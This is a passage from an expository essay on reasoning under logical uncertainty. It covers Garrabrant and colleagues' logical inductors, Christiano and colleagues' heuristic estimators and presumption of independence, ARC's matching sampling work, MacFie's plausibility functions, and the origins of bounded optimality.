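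The algorithm runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Each copy scales down any trade that could push its total losses past its budget in a world that is still open. On day n, the algorithm adds up the trades of the first n traders on the list, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). If any efficient trader exploits the market, so does this combined trader, because at least one copy of the exploiting trader has gains that remain unlimited after weighting, while the weighted losses of all the other copies total at most $2.

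The reasoner then needs prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing. Imagine that there are only two traders and one sentence. At price p, the first would buy 0.9 − p shares and has weight 1/2. The second would buy 0.3 − p shares, where a negative number means selling, and has weight 1/4. Their combined demand is

1/2 × (0.9 − p) + 1/4 × (0.3 − p) = 0.525 − 0.75p,

which is 0 when p is 0.7. At that price the first trader buys a tenth of a share after weighting, the second sells a tenth, and the reasoner risks nothing. If a proof of the sentence appears later, the first trader gains 3 cents and the second loses 3 cents. Traders that keep betting badly use up their budgets in this way and lose their influence on prices.

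When there are many sentences, a trader's demand for one may depend on the prices of all the others. Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment that adds to each price the number of shares demanded at the current prices, then raises any negative result to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader only buys at $1 or sells at $0, and it cannot profit from either. To approximate such prices, the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. Its total gain by any day is therefore less than $1, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

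These figures also limit how long an error can last. The combined trader gains less than $1 and its other members lose at most $2, so the copy of trader k with budget b gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. A budget of $1 is enough for the trader that bought φ_n, because it never risked a full dollar. If it were tenth on the list, it could gain just under $6,144, at 10 cents or more per bargain, before the reasoner had to stop underpricing the theorems. If it were hundredth, the limit would be about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars.

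Garrabrant and colleagues wanted clear proofs rather than a fast program. Their algorithm searches blindly for prices, checking each candidate list in every relevant world. They call its running time abysmal and say the algorithm is not meant for practical use. They give no definite running time because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They compare the algorithm with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, which predicts observations by weighing every computable hypothesis according to its simplicity. No program can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, but it has influenced practical ones.

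Some of this slowness is unavoidable. Suppose a reasoner could compute its prices for day n in polynomial time, and let χ_n be the sentence "the price of χ_n on day n is below 50 cents". An efficient trader could then compute the price in advance and place a fixed order, buying χ_n if the price was below 50 cents and selling it otherwise. A fixed order does not vary with the price, so it is continuous. The trader would make at least 50 cents each time and could wait for each bet to be settled before placing the next. So if the axioms can describe computations, no polynomial-time reasoner can meet the criterion as it stands. A reasoner has to out-compute the traders it faces. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the definition also works with a narrower class of traders, such as those that run in linear time. That would allow faster reasoners, but they would learn fewer patterns.

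### What follows from the criterion

To prove that logical inductors have some virtue, Garrabrant and colleagues usually describe a trader that would exploit any reasoner without it.

**Coherence in the limit.** The credence in each sentence φ converges to a limit, P_∞(φ) = lim P_n(φ). If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time. The limits are also coherent, so they are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute. Demski's assignment from 2012 also becomes coherent in the limit, so the new results mainly concern how credences behave at finite n.

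The **provability induction** theorem says that if a program can efficiently write down a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on, then lim P_n(φ_n) = 1, however long their proofs are. A similar theorem covers logical relations between sentences. For large n, the reasoner's credences on day n that the slow program will output 0, 1 and 2 on input n add up to about 1, even if the reasoner has no idea which output is right. Likewise, if exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the seven credences eventually add up to about 3.

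**Hard-to-predict digits.** Suppose a fraction p of the sentences in a sequence are true, and each can be proved or disproved from the axioms. The sequence is pseudorandom if the fraction is still p in any infinite part of it that can be picked out efficiently, even with the help of market prices. In that case lim P_n(φ_n) = p. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to digits of π so far along that computing them takes an extremely long time. If there is no efficient way to predict these digits, the credence on day n that the nth of them is a 7 approaches 10% as n grows. The credence for a given digit moves to 0 or 1 only when the reasoner can settle the question. If the price of a share that pays $1 when the digit is a 7 kept dropping to 8 cents, a trader could buy whenever it did and gain an average of 2 cents a share, because a tenth of the shares would pay out.

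License plates are different because efficient primality tests exist. Given an efficiently generated list of numbers, a single trader could test each one, so a logical inductor would learn to give each claim of primality a credence near 0 or 1. The walker's 24% would suit a market whose traders could divide only by 2, 3 and 5.

**Calibration.** Among the sentences in an efficiently generated sequence that get a credence of about 0.8 on their own day, the fraction that are true approaches about 0.8 if it approaches any limit. But the fraction may never settle. Suppose one unpredictable digit determines whether the first sentence is true, another determines the next 10, another the next 100, and so on. A credence of 0.5 is reasonable for each sentence. But if the group of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and if the next 10,000 are false, the figure drops to 10%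 or less. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that even then the average credence keeps returning to the fraction of truths, and that any lasting bias disappears if the reasoner can learn how earlier predictions turned out before it makes the next one.

**Non-dogmatism.** If the axioms do not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) < 1, and if they do not refute it, then P_∞(φ) > 0. Suppose a trader buys one share in φ when the price falls to 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. If the price fell towards 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in worlds where φ is true, and no proof would ever rule these worlds out. For a sentence that the axioms leave open, the limit is at least C × 2^(−k), where k is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a constant. For example, a logical inductor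 becomes confident that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction with a proof of fewer than a million symbols, or of any other length it can compute, but its credence that Peano arithmetic is consistent stays below 1 in the limit.

**Trust in later beliefs.** Let f(n) be some day after day n, and let E_n stand for the reasoner's expectation on day n. Then P_n(φ_n) − E_n(P_f(n)(φ_n)) approaches 0, so the reasoner does not expect its credence to rise on balance, or to fall. A stronger theorem says, roughly, that

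E_now(φ given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

A reasoner that now finds φ unlikely still gives φ a probability of at least 95% on the supposition that its own later credence in φ will be above 95%. Sentences about the reasoner's own credences cause no trouble here. For example, if χ_n is the sentence "the price of χ_n on day n is below 80 cents", then its price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows, and ends up so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 cents it will fall on.

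### Seventeen requirements

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 requirements that earlier writers had proposed for reasoning under logical uncertainty. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) report in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that they designed logical inductors to meet only the first and twelfth requirements, and that the inductors also met the ten in between as a result.

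| | Requirement | Do logical inductors meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A program can compute the credences | Yes, by design |
| 2 | Credences become coherent in the limit | Yes |
| 3 | Credences are roughly coherent before then | Yes |
| 4 | Where nothing better is known, credences follow the frequency of truth among similar claims | Yes |
| 5 | Credences are calibrated | Yes |
| 6 | Credences are not extreme without proof | Yes |
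| 7 | Every consistent theory that a program can list gets some credence | Yes |
| 8 | Given enough time, predictions of observations are as good as Solomonoff's | Yes |
| 9 | Conditional credences roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Yes |
| 10 | The reasoner knows what it believes | Yes |
| 11 | The reasoner trusts its later beliefs | Yes |
| 12 | Nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice | Yes, by design |
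| 13 | Confidence in a general claim approaches certainty as its instances accumulate | No, and nothing that meets 1 and 2 can |
| 14 | The method is fast enough to use | No |
| 15 | The reasoner can direct its thinking to what matters for a decision | No |
| 16 | The reasoner gives sensible answers about impossible suppositions | Unclear |
| 17 | Known facts can support a new theory that explains them | Unclear |

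The seventh requirement is hard to meet when a theory has infinitely many axioms, as set theory does. If a reasoner gave each axiom of set theory an independent credence of 0.5, its credence in all of them together would be 0. A logical inductor keeps its credence in the whole theory above 0, provided that the theory is consistent.

For the ninth, one divides P_n(φ and ψ) by P_n(ψ), as usual, to get the credence in φ given ψ. On an early day the reasoner may not yet have learned how "and" works for these sentences, so it might give "φ and ψ" a credence of 0.12 and ψ a credence of 0.01, which would make the conditional credence 12. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap conditional credences at 1. They prove that the resulting credences form a logical inductor for the original axioms with ψ added.

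The thirteenth is Gaifman's condition, which would force a coherent agent to be certain of every truth of arithmetic. A logical inductor does not satisfy it. The inductor's credence in a true general claim that the axioms don't prove stays below some figure less than 1 in the long run, however many instances it has checked. Sawin and Demski's result shows that a computable, non-dogmatic reasoner cannot satisfy Gaifman's condition even if it only has to meet a much weaker form of coherence.

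The fourteenth and fifteenth bear most directly on limited reasoners. A user cannot direct the algorithm to concentrate on one conjecture, and the algorithm has no method for determining when it has computed enough. It therefore does not resolve Savage's question of when further thinking is worth the effort, or the walker's question of whether to try another prime. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that another program could use a logical inductor to decide where to direct its effort, but they call this speculation.

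The example for the sixteenth is Fermat's Last Theorem. In 1993, a mathematician who was asked what would follow if the theorem were false would have said that non-modular elliptic curves exist. After the proof in 1994, the logically correct answer was that everything would follow, since anything follows from a contradiction. Until the published proofs rule out the supposition, a logical inductor has to keep credences for the case where it is true, and these are probably sensible. But the credence in the supposition goes to 0 in the limit, and there is no theorem about what happens to credences conditional on it.

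The seventeenth is the problem of old evidence, which Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit raised. Logical inductors keep finding new patterns in facts they already have, so old facts can, in a weak sense, support new ideas. But they find these patterns by running through every efficient method of detecting patterns, which doesn't explain how a scientist comes up with a theory.

### How far the theorems support the criterion

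Garrabrant and colleagues argue that because so many virtues follow from one simple criterion, the criterion captures part of good reasoning. They compare this with the case for the probability axioms, which also draws support from how much follows from ruling out Dutch books. The argument has some force. Savage wanted sensible credences about remote digits, Rudolf Carnap objected to extreme credences without proof, and Jaakko Hintikka held that people who know something also know that they know it. Their reasons differed and had nothing to do with efficient traders, so it is surprising that one condition yields all of these properties. It is more surprising that the condition also yields trust in one's later beliefs, which is hard to get in formal logic.

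Still, these ten results are not independent evidence. Most of the theorems show that if an efficient program can detect a certain kind of error, the reasoner will not keep making it forever, and the proofs work by showing that an efficient betting strategy could profit from the error. Someone who doubts that long-run errors are what matters will therefore doubt the importance of nearly all the theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that people can disagree about how well the algorithm meets requirements that it satisfies only in the limit, or with errors that shrink slowly. The requirements it clearly fails include both of those about using limited resources well.

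Exploitation is also only loosely comparable to a Dutch book. A Dutch book makes money in every world, whereas an exploiting trader needs only a chance of unlimited gains in some world that is still open, and it may never collect them. Even a coherent reasoner can be exploited in this sense. Suppose the axioms leave open every combination of truth values for an endless list of sentences, and a reasoner treats the sentences like independent tosses of a fair coin, so that its credence that the first n are all true is always 1/2ⁿ. On day 1 a trader spends $1 on two shares in the first sentence. Each day after that, it sells its shares for $1 and spends the $1 on shares in the claim that one more sentence is true as well. By day 10 it has 1,024 shares in "the first ten are all true". It can never lose more than $1, and in one of the open worlds it is ahead by $1,023, a gain that roughly doubles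 every day. The trader therefore exploits the reasoner, even though the bets are never settled and no net money changes hands after the first dollar.

To avoid this, the reasoner would have to keep some credence in the simple hypothesis that all the sentences are true. Many people think that a good reasoner should favour simple hypotheses, and the eighth requirement is similar, but a ban on sure losses does not imply it. Garrabrant and colleagues call their criterion a weakening of the ban on Dutch books. It is weaker in that it considers only efficient bettors, but stronger in that it implies the eighth requirement.

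Another objection is that too many reasoners satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if its credences are changed in any way on a finite number of days. A logical inductor could therefore give every sentence a credence of 0 for the first million days. Listing the traders in a different order also changes the algorithm's prices, and the criterion provides no basis for choosing the right order. So we cannot use the criterion to show that any particular credence on any particular day is a mistake.

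Defenders can reply that coherence also permits many different starting credences, and that Bayesians accept this. This reply only partly succeeds, because coherence still rules out some combinations of credences every day. A better reply is that logical inductors converge to the same credences wherever the theorems fix a limit. Any two of them will approach 100% on the same sequences of theorems and 10% on the same hard digits. The criterion is therefore more useful for judging a method over an endless series of questions than for judging one answer.

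Logical induction also does little to explain why a particular credence is reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that how a logical inductor updates its credences is not very transparent, and they leave open whether there is a more principled account of how to update. A mathematician who gives a conjecture a credence of 0.7 can usually offer arguments for and against it, whereas a logical inductor's 0.7 is the price at which many budgeted programs' purchases and sales cancel out. Some of those programs may be trading without any information about the conjecture's content.

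## Estimates from arguments that fall short of proof

A mathematician who believes an unproved conjecture can usually say why. In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), George Pólya collected examples of such reasons and looked for patterns in them. If conjecture A implies B, and B turns out to be true, then A becomes more credible. If A is analogous to B, and B becomes more credible, then A becomes somewhat more credible too.

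These patterns give the direction of a change in belief but not its size. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, notes that Pólya himself thought two equally expert mathematicians might weigh the same evidence differently. MacFie also recounts Kurt Gödel's discussion of the claim that, for every n, at least one digit of π between the nth and the n²th is not 0. Gödel thought the probability of this claim approached 1 as one checked more values of n. The logician George Boolos wondered whether it made sense to ask when the probability would pass 0.999.

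Someone who has checked only a few digits of π can estimate how likely it is that, for every whole number n above 1, at least one decimal digit between the nth and the n²th is not 0. The estimate treats the unchecked digits as independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The only digit between the second and the fourth is a 1, so the claim holds for n = 2. For n = 3 there are five digits in between, and the chance that they are all 0 is 1 in 100,000. For n = 4 there are eleven, and the chance is 1 in 100 billion. Someone who has checked only n = 2 can therefore be about 99.999% confident that the claim holds for every larger n, unless the digits of π have some pattern that nobody has noticed.

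### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies the assumption behind this answer. Under that assumption, someone who has probabilities for A and B but knows nothing about how they are related can multiply them to estimate the probability of both, then revise the estimate if they later find a link. The mathematician Terence Tao had stated the same rule in 2012. Judging from a sample, Christiano and colleagues thought they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of the number theory conjectures that Wikipedia listed as unsolved.

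Christiano and colleagues' main example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. About one in ln x of the numbers near x is prime, so if whether x is prime were independent of whether x + 2 is, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Corrections for 3, 5 and other primes then lower the estimate to about 8,250. The true number is 8,169. Since the estimate grows without limit as the range widens, the argument also supports the conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes, which nobody had proved when they wrote.

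The uncorrected argument applies equally well to x and x + 1, but its estimate there is badly wrong, because one of two neighbouring numbers is always even and so 2 and 3 are the only neighbouring primes. Christiano and colleagues use this case to distinguish two reasons for doubting an estimate. The probabilities allow for the first, which is that the number of twin primes in a short range may differ from the estimate by chance, but not for the second, which is that someone may discover a new link between whether one number is prime and whether the other is. Before noticing that every second number is even, someone reasoning in this way would have given probability 1 to a false claim. A probability of this kind therefore should not yet be treated as a credence to bet on.

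### Counting solutions to Fermat's equation

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. We can use a rough count to see how much of this we could have guessed without a proof. Ignoring constant factors, there are about N³ triples whose largest number is between N and 2N. For each triple, aⁿ + bⁿ − cⁿ is a whole number that could be as large as about Nⁿ, and if we know nothing else, the chance that it is exactly 0 is about 1/Nⁿ. The expected number of solutions in this range is therefore about N³/Nⁿ. The last row of the table gives the same kind of estimate for an equation with four unknowns.

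| Equation | Expected solutions between N and 2N | Expected total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² = c² | N | infinite | infinite |
| a³ + b³ = c³ | 1 | infinite | none |
| a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ | 1/N | finite | none |
| a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ | 1 | infinite | infinite |

For fourth powers, the expected number of solutions halves each time N doubles, so the total is finite. With the constants included, Christiano and colleagues put the chance of any solution at 2.8%. The smallest case that contributes to this figure is a = 6, where c could only be 7. Since 7⁴ − 6⁴ = 1105 is not a fourth power, the chance falls to 2.3%. Multiplying a solution through by 2 or 3 gives another solution, so they need only consider triples without a common factor, which lowers the chance to 1.4%. Allowing for the uneven spacing of fourth powers raises it to 1.7%, and allowing for their remainders on division by 5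 raises it to 2.2%. After checking a modest number of further cases, they are 99.99% confident that there are no solutions for any n above 3.

For cubes, the count predicts about one solution with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. There are none, which would happen by chance only about 5% of the time. The explanation is that a formula turns any solution of the cubic equation into a larger one, so different triples are not independent. A harder argument shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Once a search has found no small solutions, the estimated probability that a solution exists falls from nearly 1 to 0.

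Erdös and Ulam (1971) proved in *Some probabilistic remarks on Fermat's last theorem* that the count is right for random sets. They put each number m into a set with probability 1/m^α and asked how often two members add up to a third. When α is 2/3, which makes the set about as dense as the cubes, there are infinitely many such sums with probability 1. When α is larger, as for a set as sparse as the fourth powers, there are only finitely many. The prediction for cubes fails because cubes have algebraic structure that a random set of the same density lacks.

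No one could have told from the count alone that it would be wrong for cubes. Euler conjectured in 1769 that the equation in the last row has no solutions either. The count for that equation is the same as for cubes, but this time the count was right. Noam Elkies refuted Euler's conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution turned out to be 95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴. Someone who knew only the two counts should have been equally confident about both equations, and would have been right about one of them.

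### What to ask of an estimator

Christiano and colleagues want to make this kind of reasoning as precise as proof. A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a purported proof and accepts or rejects the proof. Their analogue is a heuristic estimator, an efficient program that takes a quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, ..., πₙ and returns an estimate, written Ẽ(X, π₁, ..., πₙ). To estimate the probability of a claim, one sets X to 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The estimator has to combine the arguments it receives, including ones that point in opposite directions, and give a default estimate when it receives none. It does not search for arguments itself.

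They ask for six properties:

- **Constants.** The estimate of a number written out in full is that number.
- **Linearity.** The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- **Respect for proofs.** Anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- **Irrelevance.** Arguments that have nothing to do with X leave its estimate alone.
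- **Order.** Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing.
- **Independence.** The estimate of XY is the product of the estimates of X and Y, unless an argument gives some reason to think that they are related.

Linearity rules out some natural estimators, such as one that returns the midpoint of the proven range. Suppose that A and B are each 0 or 1 and that nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so they add up to 1. The midpoint estimator would give ½ for each product, or 2 in total. Presuming independence gives ¼ for each, which adds up to 1.

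Linearity and respect for proofs also imply that the estimator gives two quantities equal estimates once it has a proof that they are equal. Like Hacking's rules, this requires coherence only where someone has worked out the proof. But the presumption of independence goes further by also providing an estimate when the proofs don't determine a quantity's value.

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best candidate, cumulant propagation, estimates the average result of a calculation on random inputs. It keeps track of averages, of covariances (which measure how far two quantities rise and fall together) and of similar measures for larger groups, and it sets to 0 any that no argument has mentioned. It lacks only respect for proofs. Suppose that X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, that the covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and that the covariance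 of Y and Z is also 0.9. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2 Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2 Cov(X, Z).

If nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, the method sets it to 0 and estimates the average of a square as −1.2, which is impossible. Replacing negative estimates with 0 would discard information and could break linearity. A better default is to assume that X and Z are related only through Y, which makes their covariance 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the estimate 0.42. For relations among larger groups of quantities, Christiano and colleagues did not know of a similar fix that avoided exponential work.

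### Errors that nobody could foresee

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, also require that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, a sensible estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, a proof that the second is 4 returns it to 90, and after all twenty proofs it is 78, the exact sum. Before the first proof, the expected value of the next estimate should be 90. If it were any other number, the current estimate should already have been changed to that number.

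Writing G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, the condition is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′) whenever Π′ is part of Π.

A second condition, error orthogonality, requires that

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0 whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are parts of Π.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is the estimate of another quantity X. If the two were related by the estimator's own estimate, adding a multiple of its estimate of X could improve its estimate of Y.

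Christiano and colleagues did not find a satisfactory estimator that meets these conditions. They point out that an estimator could cheat to meet the first condition by detecting when it has to estimate its own later estimate and returning its present one. It is an open question whether this trick is compatible with linearity and respect for proofs. The conditions are also hard to use in designing an estimator, because even the simplest case requires the estimator to reason about its own code.

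They therefore tried an objective version, in which errors must average out over a known range of problems. One test was to estimate the permanent of a table of numbers, which is the sum of all the products formed by taking one number from each row and each column. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, but for large tables the calculation is NP-hard. Presuming that the choices in different rows are independent gives an estimate of (1 + 2)(3 + 4)/2 = 10.5. Doing the same with columns gives (1 + 3)(2 + 4)/2 = 12, and a cruder estimate from the sum of all four numbers is 10²/8 = 12.5.

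An estimator that receives all three arguments has to combine them. The weighted sum that satisfies the objective condition for random tables gives negative answers for some tables that contain only positive numbers. Combining the arguments by multiplication (for instance, 10.5 × 12/12.5 = 10.08) avoids these negative answers but does not satisfy the condition. In a related problem, Christiano and colleagues proved that finding the right weights is at least as hard as any problem in NP, although approximate weights are sometimes easy to find. They concluded that the objective version was unlikely to succeed and left open how to state the requirement properly.

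### Competing with random samples

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the organization behind both papers, adopted the more concrete goal of matching random sampling. Sampling estimates a program's average output by running it on random inputs, and more runs improve the estimate. According to the matching sampling principle in ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an estimator that reasons from a short explanation of the program's structure can do at least as well on average in the same time. Suppose a program takes 100 bits as input and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs. Distinguishing this from 50% takes about 10,000 random runs. But if an explanation shows that only the first 10 bits matter, running the program once for each of their 1,024 possible settings gives the exact figure.

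ARC reported methods that match sampling for several random problems, including permanents of tables filled at random with 1 and −1. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends the approach to a simple type of neural network with random weights. It leaves open whether one can match sampling for very deep or narrow networks, and it describes trained networks as a key challenge. Trained networks matter most to ARC, which hopes to estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour too rare to show up in samples.

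The principle applies only to estimators that never assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose a structural argument suggests that a program's average output is 0, but the program outputs 1 on the first 100 inputs tried. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, ARC's estimator must put the average at 100/2¹⁰⁰, which is practically 0. A person who saw those outputs would conclude that the program nearly always outputs 1. This rule would be absurd as a standard for belief, and Christiano and colleagues do not propose it as one. They say that if twin primes stopped appearing, the observation should at some point override the argument. They leave such evidence out to study the deductive part of reasoning separately.

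They also suspect that when the presumption of independence fails, there is always a reason someone could find. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Mathematicians took many decades to explain this. Until then, people who trusted the count over the presumption had the more accurate belief.

### Judging the method by its scores

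MacFie also defines a standard for uncertainty about mathematics, but without mentioning arguments. In MacFie's model, a plausibility function is a program that takes any question from some class, such as "is this number prime?", and returns a number between 0 and 1. Given how often each question comes up and a limit on computation, the rational function is the one within that limit with the best expected score, by the Brier score or a similar rule. Kosoy and Appel's optimal polynomial-time estimators are based on the same idea.

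MacFie judges functions over a whole class of questions because judging them on a single question would be trivial. Some program prints the right answer to that question, and no other program can score better. Judging by the worst case does not work either, since a function that always returns ½ would then be optimal unless some permitted function could solve every case exactly. Someone must still choose the class, and the best function for one class may not be the best for another. The number on a license plate, for example, belongs to both the class of seven-digit numbers and the class of seven-digit numbers without small factors. MacFie therefore accepts that plausibilities may be partly subjective.

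The model supplies a test of success, which heuristic estimators lack. If two estimators both had all six properties, one could compare their scores on a collection of solved problems. But MacFie's criterion does not help a mathematician decide how a newly discovered argument should change a credence. It also treats a function that scores well for no intelligible reason as equal to one that scores well because it follows good arguments.

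### Arguments chosen to mislead

A valid proof is equally good whoever supplies it, but an argument that falls short of proof can mislead if the person supplying it has left out other arguments. In the example of the twenty square roots, nine of the sixth digits are 5 or more, and they add up to 60. Someone who proves only those nine digits to an estimator raises its estimate of the total from 90 to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. Someone who proves only the other eleven, which add up to 18, lowers the estimate from 90 to 58.5. Every proof is correct, but the true total is 78. The friend who listed only primes that do not divide 7614829 misled the walker in the same way.

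With twenty digits, the damage is limited because the estimate becomes exact once everything has been proved. Christiano and colleagues show that the damage can be unlimited for an infinite sum. Take the sum of f(x)/x^(2/3) over all positive whole numbers x, where each f(x) is 1 or −1 and looks like the result of a coin toss. The positive and negative terms nearly cancel, and the total is typically about 2 in size. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity. Proving only the positive values among the first million would raise the estimate to about 150, and someone could push it as high or as low as they liked by choosing which further values to prove.

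Hearing both sides does not solve the problem. Suppose instead that f(x) is 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise, so that it still averages 0. Two debaters take turns, each revealing the most helpful value left. The one arguing for a high total adds 2 each turn while the other subtracts only 1, so the estimate grows forever although the true total is finite. Knowing that the quantity lies between −1 and 1 does not help either. Christiano and colleagues construct such a quantity for which selected proofs can swing the estimate back and forth between the two ends of the range forever.

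They reply that an estimator shows what to believe given some arguments when nobody has selected them to mislead. If somebody has, a good reasoner should also consider why they offered these arguments and not others. For example, a lawyer who had stronger evidence would have used it. A heuristic estimator cannot make this inference, because by definition its input is only the arguments, not how they came to be offered. It seems reasonable to leave this inference out of the estimator, but it means that good reasoning requires more than following the arguments in hand. People can also mislead themselves with correct arguments, for example by looking for more arguments only until they get an estimate they like.

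Christiano and colleagues also reply that it seems possible to move an estimate at will by selecting arguments only when the quantity is badly behaved, such as a sum that converges only because its terms cancel. They want an estimator that, given a suitable version of the argument about twin primes, stays close to the resulting estimate whatever other arguments it is given. They concede that no estimator could do this if selected arguments could also move estimates of ordinary quantities at will, and that the whole project would then be in doubt. They have not proved that ordinary quantities avoid this problem.

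ARC's later work controls where the explanation comes from. In one version of the matching sampling principle, a second program tracks how the first is built and generates the explanation along the way. The estimator may have to accept parts of this explanation without checking them, but its estimates must be accurate on average over all the programs that the building process might produce. This protects a reasoner who can choose a reliable source of arguments, but a juror listening to two lawyers has no such choice and still has to work out what each has left out.

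## Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine and task

A reasoner has to decide which arguments to look for and when to stop. With a heuristic estimator, someone else makes this decision, and logical inductors have no method for making it. Under bounded optimality, this decision is part of what is evaluated. A machine reasons well by this standard if it runs the program that, of all those it could run, performs best in the situations it is likely to face. Slow thinking and wrong answers both count against a program because they make its results worse.

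### How theorists came to count the cost of thinking

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the perfectly rational agent of economic theory with one whose behaviour is possible for organisms with limited information and computing power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon pointed out that an exact analysis of chess would involve examining more positions than there are molecules in the universe, and saw no reason to expect everyday problems to be easier.

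Simon's best-known alternative is satisficing, which means examining options until one is good enough and then taking it. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer above £300,000 without estimating what later buyers would pay. In 1976 Simon used the term "procedural rationality" for the broader task of balancing the quality of decisions against the effort of making them.

I. J. Good observed in 1952 that applying the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort. His type II rationality, which he defined in 1971, accounts for both.

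*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz 2013, first appeared in 1987) developed this idea for programs that advise doctors. Horvitz divides the value of a computation into two parts. The object-related value is the benefit of knowing more about the patient. The inference-related value covers the effects of the computing itself, such as delay, or a doctor's inability to follow the program's reasoning. The two may interact, so one cannot always find the total value by subtracting the harm from the benefit.

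Horvitz remarks that limited resources can "convert the strictest formalists into admirers of heuristics". Suppose an exact analysis finds the right treatment 95% of the time but takes an hour, while a rule of thumb finds it 80% of the time immediately. The right treatment saves 90% of patients if they get it immediately and 60% if they get it an hour later, and the wrong treatment saves nobody. The exact analysis then saves 57% of patients and the rule of thumb saves 72%.

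### Why the standard applies to programs

Horvitz already used the term "bounded optimality", but Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), gave it a precise definition. They contrast it with three other standards, which are easiest to compare for a computer that plays chess against a clock:

- **Perfect rationality.** At every moment the computer does whatever has the highest expected value, given what it has observed. Working out a good move takes time, so no real program can do this.
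- **Calculative rationality.** The computer eventually finds the move that would have been best when it started thinking. A program that searches every possible continuation meets this standard, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and will lose on time.
- **Metalevel rationality.** For each move, the computer carries out whichever calculations lead to the best result within the time limit. This is how Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's type II rationality.
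- **Bounded optimality.** The computer runs the program that gets the best results on that computer, on average, against the opponents it will meet.

Metalevel rationality accounts for the time spent on calculations but not the time spent choosing them. A chess program that examined only the positions that matter would first have to identify them, which is often harder than choosing the move. Good suggested a fairly simple way to select positions, though it is far from the best possible. Russell and Subramanian doubt that an agent could justify using such a method if it aims to deliberate as well as possible about its current decision. The method is easier to justify as part of a program that will make thousands of decisions, because choosing quickly what to think about may give better results overall than choosing carefully.

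The walker with the license plate, who estimated the value of each division before doing it, could make the same change. If estimating takes effort, someone who bets on seven-digit plates every day may do better with a fixed rule, such as "divide by the primes up to 19, and take the bet if none of them divides the number". The rule will sometimes waste a division or stop too soon, but it is still the right one if identifying those cases would take more effort than it saved.

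Russell and Subramanian see a parallel in ethics, where some utilitarians came to judge general rules by their consequences instead of individual acts. They also cite a result about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If the players know how many rounds they will play and have unlimited reasoning power, the only equilibrium is to betray every time. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that if each player must instead choose a simple machine to play for them, there is an equilibrium in which the machines mostly cooperate, as long as the number of internal states in each machine is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

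### The definition

An agent function f specifies an action for every possible history of observations. It describes only the agent's behaviour, not how the agent produces it.

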